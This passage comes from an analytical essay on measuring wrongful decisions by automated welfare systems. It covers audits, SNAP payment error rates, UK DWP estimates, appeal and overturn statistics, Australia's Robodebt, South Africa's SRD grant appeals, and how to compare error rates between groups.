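One such mistake is to defer to the system. Suppose the auditors can see that the system flagged a claim, and this leads them to uphold one in five of the stops they would otherwise have found wrong. The office would then publish an error rate of 64%, with an interval of 59% to 69% that looks precise but excludes the true rate of 80%.

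Bad data is harder to deal with, because hiding the system's answer from the auditor does not help. An auditor who opens the wage file of the part-time worker whose two paydays fell in one month will see the same doubled income and agree that she earned too much. If 1,500 of the 4,000 wrong stops came from faults like this, an audit that relied on the files would put the error rate at 50%. Auditors would find those 1,500 errors only by asking the workers or their employers.

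Until 2021–22, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) audited the State Pension only for official errors, using information it already held. Its reviewers then began to check the whole claim and contact pensioners, which allowed them to identify new types of error, according to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). DWP warns against comparing estimates from before and after the change.

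Michigan had this problem too, in addition to the suspected fault in importing records into MiDAS. Its unemployment agency relied on employers' reports of quarterly wages, and it later discovered that some of the claimants it accused had earned their wages outside the weeks for which they claimed benefits. An auditor who saw only the quarterly totals would have upheld those accusations.

### The reviews of MiDAS

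Michigan reviewed the fraud findings it made between October 2013 and August 2015 in stages. The figures for the early stages come from Associated Press reports from January and May 2017. The final figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Review | Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
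|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | Computer only | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim result, May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | About 14,000 | 44% |
| Full review, August 2017 | Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The full review covered all 62,784 fraud penalties that claimants had not appealed, so it has no sampling error. Michigan reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. That fits the estimate of about 40,000 people wrongly accused, since some people had more than one penalty.

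The widely cited 93% reversal rate came from the first 22,427 cases reviewed and was 8 points higher than the final rate for computer-only cases. If those first cases had been a random sample, the two rates would have been within about a third of a point of each other. If they were all among the 40,195 computer-only cases, the reversal rate for the rest must have been about 75%. Either the first batch was untypical or the reviewers changed their standard. A random sample of 400 cases would have had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so it would probably have given a better estimate than the first 22,427 did.

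The error rate was about half as high, at 44%, when a person was involved, and that involvement may explain part of the difference. But MiDAS referred only some cases to investigators, and those cases may have differed from the rest. The agency was also reviewing its own findings, and its reviewers may have been more reluctant to overturn a colleague's finding than a computer's. Even if the investigators did help, more than two in five of their fraud findings were wrong.

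These percentages also depend on what counts as an error. The Michigan agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85% is therefore the false discovery rate for fraud, and the rate for overpayment must be much lower. The fraud rate matters because fraud findings triggered the penalties, but a system that only asked people to repay overpayments would have looked far more accurate on the same cases. An audit therefore has to use the same definition of error as the decision it is auditing.

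### Quality control in SNAP

SNAP, the US food stamp programme, paid $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people in the 2025 fiscal year. Its permanent error audit, called quality control, applies however the state reached its decision. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, each state uses stratified sampling every month, reviewing a random sample of the households on SNAP and a separate sample of those it refused, suspended or cut off. Federal staff then re-check some of the state's cases and adjust its error rate if their results differ.

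The cases in payment produce the payment error rate. Kevin Corinth, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, sets out the formula in *Paying for Payment Errors* (2026):

payment error rate = sum of the households' payment errors ÷ total benefits paid

If a household should get $300 a month and the state pays it $400 or $200, the error is $100. If the state pays $350, the error is zero, because the rules ignore differences of $58 or less for eligible households. If the household was not eligible, the whole payment is an error, however small.

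In fiscal 2025 the national SNAP payment error rate was 10.62%. The US Department of Agriculture (2026) described this as "significant waste at the state level" and put the total at $10.1 billion. But that total includes underpayments, which *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) reports were 1.33% of benefits. About $1.3 billion of the "waste" was therefore money that families should have received and didn't.

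Some of the overpayments counted in the error rate for SNAP, the US food assistance program, were not losses. *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports that since 2022 reviewers have counted the entire benefit as an overpayment in cases with certain procedural errors, even if the household was eligible and got the right amount. The rate also depends on timing, because reviewers look at a household's circumstances in the sampled month, which may have changed since the state approved the claim. States can choose whether people must report most small changes or only the ones likely to affect their eligibility, as Code for America's *Common Missteps on the Road to Lower SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026) describes.

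A different measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers refused and terminated cases. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* gives a national rate of 43.81% for fiscal 2024, with the highest rate, 82.30%, in Georgia. *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2025), from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), gives a preliminary figure of 38.52% for fiscal 2025, based on the states' own reviews.

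The USDA Food and Nutrition Service counts an error if the decision was wrong, but also if the state did not follow its procedures, sent an unclear notice or acted late, so the 44% figure does not mean that 44% of refusals went to eligible people. If the invented office left a required sentence out of its standard letter, all 5,000 of its stops would count as errors, whether 4,000 of the people were entitled or only 40. Bad notices do harm people, but measuring wrongful refusals requires a separate count of incorrect decisions.

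### Does the payment error rate reward wrongful refusal?

Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. Under a July 2025 law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay a share from October 2027. The share is 5% of benefits for a rate between 6% and 8%, 10% for a rate between 8% and 10%, and 15% above that. States face no such penalty for their error rate on refusals. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that states will pay roughly $9 billion in the first year under the new rule.

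A small difference in the error rate can move a state into a band with a much larger bill. Michigan's rate was 9.89%, and Bergh and Rosenbaum put its bill at about $300 million. Another 0.11 points would have raised that to about $450 million. Samples can't reliably measure differences this small. If a state sampled 1,000 households and the rate behaved like a simple proportion, the margin of error would be almost 2 points either way, about the width of a whole band. The rate is a ratio of dollars, so this is only a rough guide. The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* points out that a state's share depends solely on this rate.

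Strangely, a state with an error rate of 13.33% or more in 2025 pays nothing in the first year. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% and may now owe about $100 million.

Critics argue that the rule gives states a reason to turn eligible people away, since wrongly refusing a family does not raise the payment error rate. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, adds that Congress abolished the programme's performance bonuses in 2018, which left states with no reward for access.

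Corinth replies that refusing people does not automatically lower the error rate. Suppose a state pays out *B* dollars, of which *E* are errors, and is considering a household that would get *b* dollars with an expected error of *e*. Enrolling the household changes the rate from *E*/*B* to (*E* + *e*)/(*B* + *b*), which is lower whenever *e*/*b* is less than *E*/*B*. So if the household's payments would be more accurate than the state's average, refusing it leaves the rate higher than enrolling it would.

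He is right about the algebra, but the same algebra shows whom it pays to refuse. Imagine a state that pays $100 million a month with $10 million of errors, so its rate is 10% and its share is 15%:

- **Refusing pensioners with steady incomes.** They receive $10 million, of which $0.2 million is wrong. Without them the rate is 9.8 ÷ 90, or 10.9%, so the state has gained nothing on its error rate.
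- **Refusing workers with irregular hours.** They also receive $10 million, of which $3 million is overpaid. Without them the rate is 7 ÷ 90, or 7.8%, and the state's share drops to 5%. Its bill falls from $15 million a month to $4.5 million (ignoring the delay of up to three years before a rate takes effect).

The workers lose $7 million a month that they were entitled to. Corinth accepts that the formula creates greater risks for eligible households whose circumstances are hard to verify. He also notes that once a state pays any share, it saves money on every household it doesn't enrol, whether or not the decision is accurate.

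The formula doesn't encourage states to underpay the people they do enrol. An underpayment raises the rate by more than an overpayment of the same size, because underpaying also shrinks the total benefits in the denominator. Overpaying an eligible household by up to $58 lowers the rate.

It is less clear whether states have responded by refusing eligible people. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and by half in Arizona, while unemployment rose slightly. The special rules for the first years give some states a stronger incentive to cut errors than others, and Corinth found no link between the strength of that incentive and the fall in caseloads. This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but it can't rule out a response that all states shared. The same law also extended work requirements and removed some refugees' eligibility,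 which could also have reduced caseloads. The evidence from individual states is mixed. Alaska, which is exempt in the first year, was the only state whose caseload did not fall, but Georgia is also exempt and its caseload fell by more than half a million people.

The rule rewards a particular kind of wrongful refusal, but nobody has yet shown how often this has happened. The best evidence would be the share of refusals in each state that were wrong about eligibility, before and after July 2025, excluding errors in notices and timing. Reviewers already record whether each sampled refusal was accurate.

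### AI tools for cutting the error rate

Several states are buying AI to lower their SNAP payment error rates. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to check for mistakes before the state approves a case. It reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Michigan pays out roughly $3 billion a year in SNAP benefits, so at its 2025 error rate it would make about $74 million of errors in three months. The $150,000 is about 0.2% of that, although an error that staff catch early might otherwise have recurred for months.

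Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that scores cases by risk. SAS reported that the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. The state says the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same technology for nearly $900,000, and Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning.

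Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia stress that caseworkers make the decisions. But Michigan, which also ran MiDAS, has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly. The state could find out without a new audit, because quality control already draws random samples of approved and refused cases. If the state recorded which of them MiCARA had flagged, reviewers could estimate the tool's hit rate and miss rate, and compare wrongful refusals among flagged and unflagged households. If flagged cases are rare in the samples, the state would have to sample them more heavily.

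### The UK's annual estimates

DWP runs a similar audit of British benefits every year. For 2025–26 its reviewers examined 13,043 randomly chosen claims, about 0.05% of the total, including 3,998 Universal Credit claims, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). Reviewers check the department's records on each claim for official mistakes. They then interview the claimant, usually by telephone, and ask for evidence such as bank statements. Expert checkers reassess some of the completed reviews.

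DWP found overpayments equal to 3.2% of spending (£9.9 billion) and underpayments equal to 0.4% (£1.2 billion). For Universal Credit, overpayments were 8.5% of spending, but 24% of claims were wrong by some amount. By the formula above, the margin of error on the 24% is about 1.3 percentage points.

These figures include a good deal of judgement about people's motives. Reviewers can classify an overpayment as fraud on suspicion of intent alone. If a claimant does not supply evidence, DWP ends the claim and initially assumes fraud, then looks at the case again four months later. DWP used to restart payments to returning Universal Credit claimants without further checks, so it had no way of removing the assumed fraud. It now checks these claimants, which alone cut the fraud estimate for 2024–25 by £130 million.

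In its *Report on Accounts* (2026), the National Audit Office also objects that DWP counts some undeclared benefit income as claimant error, even though DWP's own records show which other benefits the claimant receives.

The bigger weakness for measuring harm is that DWP samples only claims in payment, so its sample can't include claims it has wrongly refused or stopped. If the invented office used this method after stopping its 5,000 claims, reviewers would sample the remaining 95,000 and find that about 1% of the claimants were not entitled, down from 2% before the system existed. The system would appear to have halved the problem, and the estimate would leave out the 4,000 entitled people who had lost their money.

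DWP has considered refused claims and decided that they make little difference. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, it calculated that underpayments would rise by £8.4 million if refused claims had the same error rate as paid ones. If every refused claimant appealed and won as often as those who do appeal, the figure would be £304.8 million. DWP reasonably regards that as an unrealistic worst case, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But there is no good reason to assume the lower figure either, and the higher one is 36 times as large. For Universal Credit, DWP had no appeals information. The American audit is better here because it samples refusals directly.

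The British figures are more informative about people who receive too little because of their own mistakes. DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that claimants could have received another £3.7 billion, or 1.2% of spending, if they had reported their circumstances accurately. One in five claims for Disability Living Allowance paid too little because people had not told DWP that they needed more help or that their condition had worsened.

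DWP used to count money that claimants missed because they hadn't supplied the right information as underpayment. From 2023–24 it moved these sums to a separate publication, arguing that in law nobody is entitled to an increase until they supply that information. The National Audit Office accepts the legal point but still adds the two together, for a total shortfall of £4.9 billion, four times the official underpayment. The combined figure seems better for measuring harm, because a family is short of the same money whoever made the mistake. DWP's new target, to cut overpayments to 2.8% by 2028–29, covers neither kind of shortfall.

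Neither estimate includes people who never claim. Up to 910,000 families missed out on up to £2.5 billion of Pension Credit in 2023–24, according to DWP data reported in IFA Magazine's *Call for stronger pension awareness as almost a million retirees miss out*. DWP's *Income-related benefits* (2025) covers only pensioners' benefits, and the department says it currently cannot estimate how many people are entitled to Universal Credit but do not receive it.

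## Appeals and complaints

DWP's annual audit leaves out people whose claims it has refused or stopped. Some of those people object, though, and an agency can count the objections at almost no cost. The usual figures are:

- **Appeal rate**: the share of adverse decisions that the person formally challenges.
- **Overturn rate**: the share of challenged decisions that the agency or a tribunal changes in the person's favour.
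- **Complaint volume**: the number of complaints that an agency records in a given period.

Suppose the invented office stopped payments to 5,000 people, 600 of them appealed, and 360 won. The appeal rate is 12% and the overturn rate is 60%.

Counting rules can change these figures a lot. If the office concedes 120 of the 360 cases before a hearing and publishes results for hearings only, it will report that 240 of 480 appeals succeeded, or 50%. Conceding bad cases early is decent, but leaving them out of the published results makes the office look more accurate than it is.

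Complaints cover more problems than appeals do, because people can complain about a six-week wait or a confusing letter as well as a decision. They are also harder to interpret. An agency can uphold a complaint and apologise without changing the decision, and the number of complaints means little without the number of claims they came from. Ninety complaints would be a lot from 5,000 stopped claims but very few from all 100,000 claims. Using the larger total can hide a problem, and HMRC made roughly this mistake when it was reassured by a complaints figure that covered every child benefit claim.

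### Few appeals, few errors?

An official who sees these figures might reason like this:

1. Someone who wrongly loses their money has a strong reason to appeal.
2. So almost everyone the office wronged will have appealed.
3. Of the 5,000 people, 600 appealed and 360 of them won.

Therefore the office made about 360 mistakes, an error rate of 7%.

The first and third statements are true. The second doesn't follow from the first, because people often fail to do things they have a strong reason to do. In this office 4,000 of the stops were wrong, so the official's figure is off by a factor of eleven.

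Some algebra shows where the reasoning breaks. Let *N* be the number of stops and *q* the share of them that were wrong. A share *a* of the wronged people appeal, and a share *b* of the others do. A valid appeal succeeds with probability *s*, and an invalid one never succeeds. Then:

appeals = *N* × [*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*]

successful appeals = *N* × *q* × *a* × *s*

Rearranging the second line gives the error rate:

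*q* = successful appeals ÷ (*N* × *a* × *s*)

The office knows *N* and the number of successful appeals, and it might make a fair guess at *s*. It doesn't know *a*, because calculating *a* requires the number of people it wronged, which is what it wants to find out. The official in the example has implicitly assumed that *a* and *s* are both 100%.

If 90% of valid appeals succeed, the formula becomes *q* = 0.08 ÷ *a*. Two very different offices could then publish identical appeal figures:

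| | 80% of stops wrong | 24% of stops wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly stopped | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Of whom appeal | 400 (10%) | 400 (33%) |
| People rightly stopped | 1,000 | 3,800 |
| Of whom appeal | 200 (20%) | 200 (about 5%) |
| **Total appeals** | **600** | **600** |
| **Successful appeals** | **360** | **360** |
| Wronged people who never appeal | 3,600 | 800 |

The office must have wronged at least 400 people, since 360 is 90% of 400, and it must have been right about at least 200. The appeal figures therefore put the error rate between 8% and 96%, a range too wide to be very useful.

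Wronged people could easily appeal less often than the others, as they do in the office with the 80% error rate. Out-of-date records cause wrong flags and also cause letters to go to old addresses, so the people with the best grounds for an appeal may never hear that they can make one. If wronged people did appeal at least as often as the others, the error rate could be no higher than the share of valid cases among the appeals, which is 400 out of 600, or 67%.

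Critics of an agency sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat the overturn rate as the error rate. Both offices in the table have an overturn rate of 60%, which is 20 points below the error rate in one and 36 points above it in the other.

The best way to tell the two offices apart is to audit decisions that nobody appealed. Each office has 4,400 of these, of which 82% are wrong in the first office and 18% in the second. Re-deciding a random 100 would be enough, because it would estimate the error rate to within about 8 points.

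The office could also pick 500 claimants at random from those whose payments were stopped, telephone them, and offer to file an appeal for anyone who wants one. Without the calls, it would expect about 36 successful appeals from this group. If only 24% of the stops were wrong, there could not be many more than 108 successful appeals, even if every wronged person appealed. A result of 200 would therefore rule out an error rate of 24%. This method costs more than an audit if the tribunal has to hear all the cases, but some of the people who were wronged get their money back.

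### Who appeals and who doesn't

Few benefit systems publish both rates. Scottish law requires ministers to report part of the information needed, namely how many people gained the right to appeal to a tribunal and how many used it, according to the Scottish Government's *Social Security (Scotland) Act 2018* progress report. DWP had no appeals information for Universal Credit when it estimated the effect of leaving out refused claims.

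Some of the best current figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to provide cover under Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. All of these insurers require prior authorisation for at least some care, meaning they must approve it before the patient receives it. Some use AI to review the requests, but the published figures don't separate those requests from the rest.

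*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000) and did not appeal the other 3.6 million. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials (about 380,000).

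If every reversed denial was wrong and every other denial was right, 380,000 denials were wrong, or 9% of the total. If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number is 3.3 million. The true number is probably between the two, since people with good cases are likely to appeal more often, but the range is wide. KFF also notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the right documents. An insurer that denies an incomplete request and approves it once it is complete has arguably made no mistake, even though the patient has waited longer for care.

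The rates also differ greatly between types of care. KFF has 2022 figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires prior authorisation for only a few services.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| – ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| – some hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
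| – some medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% |

Equipment denials drew the fewest appeals, but those appeals had the highest success rate (64%). People may have appealed only their strongest cases, in which case the overturn rate would fall if more people appealed. I would not rely on this pattern, because it does not hold among the private insurers. Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest overturn rate (51%), although it is unusual in that it generally runs its own hospitals.

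Almost nine in ten denials of care go unchallenged, although more than eight in ten appeals succeed. These patients start with the support of the doctor who ordered the care, whereas someone who has lost a benefit usually has no professional on their side.

People mostly fail to appeal for mundane reasons. Letters go to the wrong address, as some did in Michigan, or people open them after the deadline. Some people assume that an official figure must be right, or no longer have the papers that would prove it wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes others who could not answer the government's letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. These obstacles probably affect most the people who can least afford to lose the money, which would make appeals a less reliable measure of harm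 as the harm becomes more severe.

People may also decide that an appeal is hopeless. South Africa's Department of Social Development refuses almost all appeals over one of its grants. Its director of appeals, John Mokoele, said that most appellants "now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results", according to The Citizen's *SRD grant*. He was describing the effect of better checks, but if people stop appealing because they expect to lose, the appeal rate will fall whether or not the decisions are good.

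### Robodebt

People who appealed under Australia's Robodebt scheme identified its central fault years before the government stopped using the method. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits, used it to look for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

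The system used income averaging. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave earnings for longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided each total evenly across the fortnights in that period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose someone earned $26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at $2,000 each. She was unemployed for the other 13 and claimed a benefit of $500 a fortnight, correctly declaring that she had no income. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (the real rules were more complicated), she should have received only $50 in each fortnight she claimed. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 × 13 = $5,850, although she owes nothing. The method gives the right answer for people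 with steady earnings throughout the period, but they are much less likely to need unemployment benefits.

Normally, whoever claims a debt has to show that it exists. Under Robodebt, DHS wrote to people about the mismatch and left them to explain it, which could mean finding payslips from five years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, DHS used the averaged figure to calculate the debt. It passed some of the debts to private collection agencies. The scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

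#### The tribunal decisions

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions and could replace them with its own. Shorten, then the minister for government services, said in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a reply to Parliament, that the tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions from 2016. One tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled against the method in several cases in 2017.

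DHS did not appeal against Carney's decisions or the similar ones that followed. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. Without appeals, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, was "shielded from the adverse publicity", in the commission's words.

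Each person who won an appeal had their own debt corrected, but the department kept using the method on everyone else. An official who looked only at the totals could even have been somewhat reassured, since people with incorrect debts were appealing and getting them fixed.

Some officials did not read the decisions. The New Daily reported that Ms Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, had not read the key ruling. She told the commission that even a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, which is about 33 per person. Most of those staff no doubt had other work, but searching for the word "averaging" would have left far fewer decisions to read. Bundy had also not read legal advice from 2014 that the method would be unlawful.

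A first-tier tribunal decision settles one person's case and does not bind the government in others, so the department was free to disagree with the tribunal about the law. But the Federal Court said in a 2021 judgment, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, that the government could have appealed to a court and obtained a final answer on whether averaging was legal. The court thought that either heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them could have avoided the hardship.

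#### Complaints and the Ombudsman

Complaints were also a warning. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA, but the government continued it until November 2019, when it announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

After a 2017 inquiry, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked for clearer letters and better help for the people receiving them, but left the legality of averaging unresolved. Complaints are often limited as evidence because people report the problems they can see. Here they complained about things such as confusing letters and long phone waits, and few were in a position to know that the calculation had no basis in law.

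The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest that the departments may not have been open with the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission recommended a legal duty on department heads to assist the Ombudsman's investigations, a stronger power for the Ombudsman to obtain information, and a log of communications between the departments and the Ombudsman. It also criticised the Ombudsman's office, as barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes.

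#### The Royal Commission and the settlement

Catherine Holmes, the commissioner, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she described averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable".

The Robodebt royal commission made 57 recommendations, including a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise important legal or policy issues and sending them to senior officials. Another would have the tribunal's successor publish first-instance social security decisions of that kind. The commission also recommended that departments not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it, and that they let independent experts examine the rules behind automated decisions. None of these recommendations would have departments publish their appeal or overturn rates.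 That seems a missed opportunity, though the rates would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because the useful information was in the reasons for the decisions. Once one ruling had correctly found that income averaging could not prove a debt, the same reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone.

In June 2026 a Federal Court judge, Jonathan Beach, approved a settlement that gives $475 million to about 125,000 Robodebt victims, an average of $3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). This adds to an earlier settlement of $112 million, which did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. SBS News puts the total cost of the scheme to the government at more than $2.4 billion. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the new payments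 will be tax-free and are due before the end of 2026.

### An appeal that repeats the check

Robodebt's victims could at least appeal to someone who would review their case afresh. The formula above represents this as a 90% chance that a valid appeal succeeds. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how the figures change when that chance is close to zero.

The government created the grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month (about $23) to around 8 million people. To qualify, a person must earn or receive no more than R624 a month. A rule-based system checks this by looking for the applicant in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asking the bank how much money came into their account.

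Both checks make mistakes. The government doesn't keep the databases up to date, so people still show up as students or recipients of unemployment insurance when they no longer are. The bank check counts every deposit as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, points out that a deposit might be a temporary loan or money the person is holding for someone else.

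A woman with no income might receive R700 from her sister to buy school shoes for the sister's children. Because the deposit is above the R624 limit, the system would refuse her the grant for that month. She would have 90 days to appeal, and could do so only online. Regulation 6(c) bars appellants from submitting evidence they did not provide with their application, and the online application has no place for extra evidence, so she could not send the shop receipt or a note from her sister. The tribunal would check the data again, find the same R700 and refuse her again.

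The Citizen reports that the department approved about 112,000 of roughly 10 million appeals in the last financial year, or about 1%. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Jason Brickhill, the lawyer for the two organisations challenging the system, told the court in August 2026 that there were a million appeals a month and that 99% failed. He called this "a massive red flag".

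The fact that 99% of appeals fail doesn't by itself show that the refusals were wrong. The 1.1% overturn rate is the share of appeals that are valid multiplied by the chance that a valid appeal succeeds. If valid appeals succeed 90% of the time, only about 1.2% of appeals are valid and the system is excellent. If a third of appeals are valid, they succeed only about 3% of the time and the tribunal is nearly useless. The overturn rate is consistent with both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the appeal works.

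A January 2025 judgment by the High Court of South Africa gives fairly strong evidence about appeals, at least on the rules as they stood when the case was heard. In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala recorded that the government had conceded that appellants could not add evidence and that the databases were unreliable. Yet the Treasury defended the bank check partly by arguing that anyone it wrongly excluded could appeal, and that the government could widen the appeal process later. Twala found the automated checks unfair and unreasonable. He ruled that the ban on new evidence, the database and bank checks, and the rule that people could apply only online were unconstitutional. In his view, an appeal should be a complete rehearing with a fresh decision.

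It is much less clear how many people the system wrongly refuses. Brickhill told the appeal court that the databases might wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants. The applicants gave the High Court a similar figure, 35%, from a 2021 report by researchers at the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit. The researchers inferred that figure by assuming that the unemployment data was one to two years old and that people moved in and out of work quickly. They did not count wrong refusals, and their estimate predates some of the current rules. An audit of a few hundred refusals would be much more informative than either side's figures.

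The government's lawyers told the appeal court that refused applicants learn the reason and can correct their details in the relevant database, and that the tribunal then checks again. This would help somebody whom the student aid scheme still lists as a student, if the scheme updates the record in time, but it would not help the woman with the school shoes, because her bank record is accurate. Twala had already called it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for updating the government's databases.

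The appeal court heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government is holding back its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

Appeals also miss people who never apply, because they have no refusal to appeal. The High Court recorded that applications for the grant fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million between March and April 2022, when the government tightened the rules and made applications online-only. Some of the people who stopped applying will have been over the new, lower income limit, but others may have been eligible and had no smartphone.

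A low overturn rate is very weak evidence that a system is accurate if appellants cannot submit new evidence or if the person deciding the appeal cannot depart from the system's data. Anyone citing the rate as a sign of accuracy should check both conditions first.

### What appeals do well

Appeals are a poor way to estimate how many decisions are wrong, but a good way to learn that something has gone wrong, and often what it is.

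Appeals and complaints can reveal problems quickly. The invented office receives about 12 appeals a week, and chance alone would rarely push that above 20. If 35 arrive in one week in March, the office should look at what changed in February. An audit might take months to find the same problem. Problems can show up even sooner in telephone calls, as they did at HMRC, because people call before they write. A fall in appeals is not a reliable sign of improvement, though. If they drop from 12 a week to 4, the system may have improved, or the office may have removed the paragraph about appeals from its letter.

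Successful appeals also come with reasons. Suppose the office sorts its 360 successful appeals by cause:

| Why the stop was wrong | Successful appeals |
|---|---|
| Two paydays fell in one month | 135 |
| The claimant never received the request for evidence | 90 |
| The system matched the claimant to the wrong person | 72 |
| Other | 63 |

Other people besides the 135 also had two paydays in a month. If the system logged which rule triggered each flag, staff can find every stop that came from that rule and check the wages with the employers. In this office, 1,500 of the wrong stops had this cause, so the search would find another 1,365 people, nearly all of whom had never appealed. The office could pay them without waiting for complaints, then fix the rule. DHS could have done much the same in 2017, since it knew which debts it had raised by averaging.

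The table reliably shows which faults exist, but not how common each one is. Someone who never received the request for evidence may well not have received the letter about appeals either. The 90 people in the second row found out anyway, perhaps when their rent payment bounced, and there could be a thousand more who never appealed.

Clusters by office or team can be useful in the same way. Suppose one team stopped 500 claims and lost 90 appeals, or 18% of its stops, while the other teams stopped 4,500 and lost 270, or 6%. The first team may be careless, or it may be applying a local rule of thumb. It may also be just as good as the others but near a busy advice centre whose staff help people to appeal. Re-deciding 50 random stops from that team and 50 from the rest would probably show which explanation is right if the difference is large. At two hours a case, this would take one person about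 five weeks.

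## Differences in error between groups

Wrong stops can cluster among claimants of one age, nationality or sex. The overall error rate doesn't show this because it averages all claimants together. A disparity is a difference between groups in how often a system flags them, wrongly flags them or refuses them. Analysts often express it as a relative likelihood, which is one group's rate divided by the comparison group's rate, so 1 means the two rates are equal.

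Suppose 80,000 of the invented office's claimants belong to group A and 20,000 to group B. In each group, 2% are not entitled to their payments. The system raises 2,500 flags in each group.

| | Group A | Group B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80,000 | 20,000 | |
| Not entitled | 1,600 | 400 | |
| Rightly flagged | 800 | 200 | |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,700 | 2,300 | |
| **Flag rate** | 3.1% | 12.5% | 4.0 |
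| **Hit rate** | 32% | 8% | 0.25 |
| **False positive rate** | 2.2% | 11.7% | 5.4 |
| **Miss rate** | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

Flag rates show which groups bear the burden of being checked. They are the easiest to compare because the office doesn't need outcome data and could calculate them the day after the system ran.

The hit rates show how strong a flag is as evidence. A caseworker who knew them would be very skeptical of a flag on someone in group B, because 23 out of 25 of those flags are wrong.

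The false positive rate shows an honest person's risk of being flagged. Comparing this rate between groups matters most to claimants, but it is also the hardest comparison to make, because it requires an audit that includes claims the office didn't flag.

A ratio doesn't show how many people a disparity affects, so the office should also publish a count. If the system wrongly flagged honest people in group B at group A's rate, it would flag 425 of them instead of 2,300. The disparity therefore accounts for 1,875 wrong stops, nearly half of the office's total.

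### "They are flagged more because they commit more fraud"

An official might defend the system like this:

1. The system does not know which group anybody belongs to. It flags claims that show signs of fraud.
2. It flags group B four times as often as group A.
3. So signs of fraud are four times as common in group B.

Therefore group B commits more fraud.

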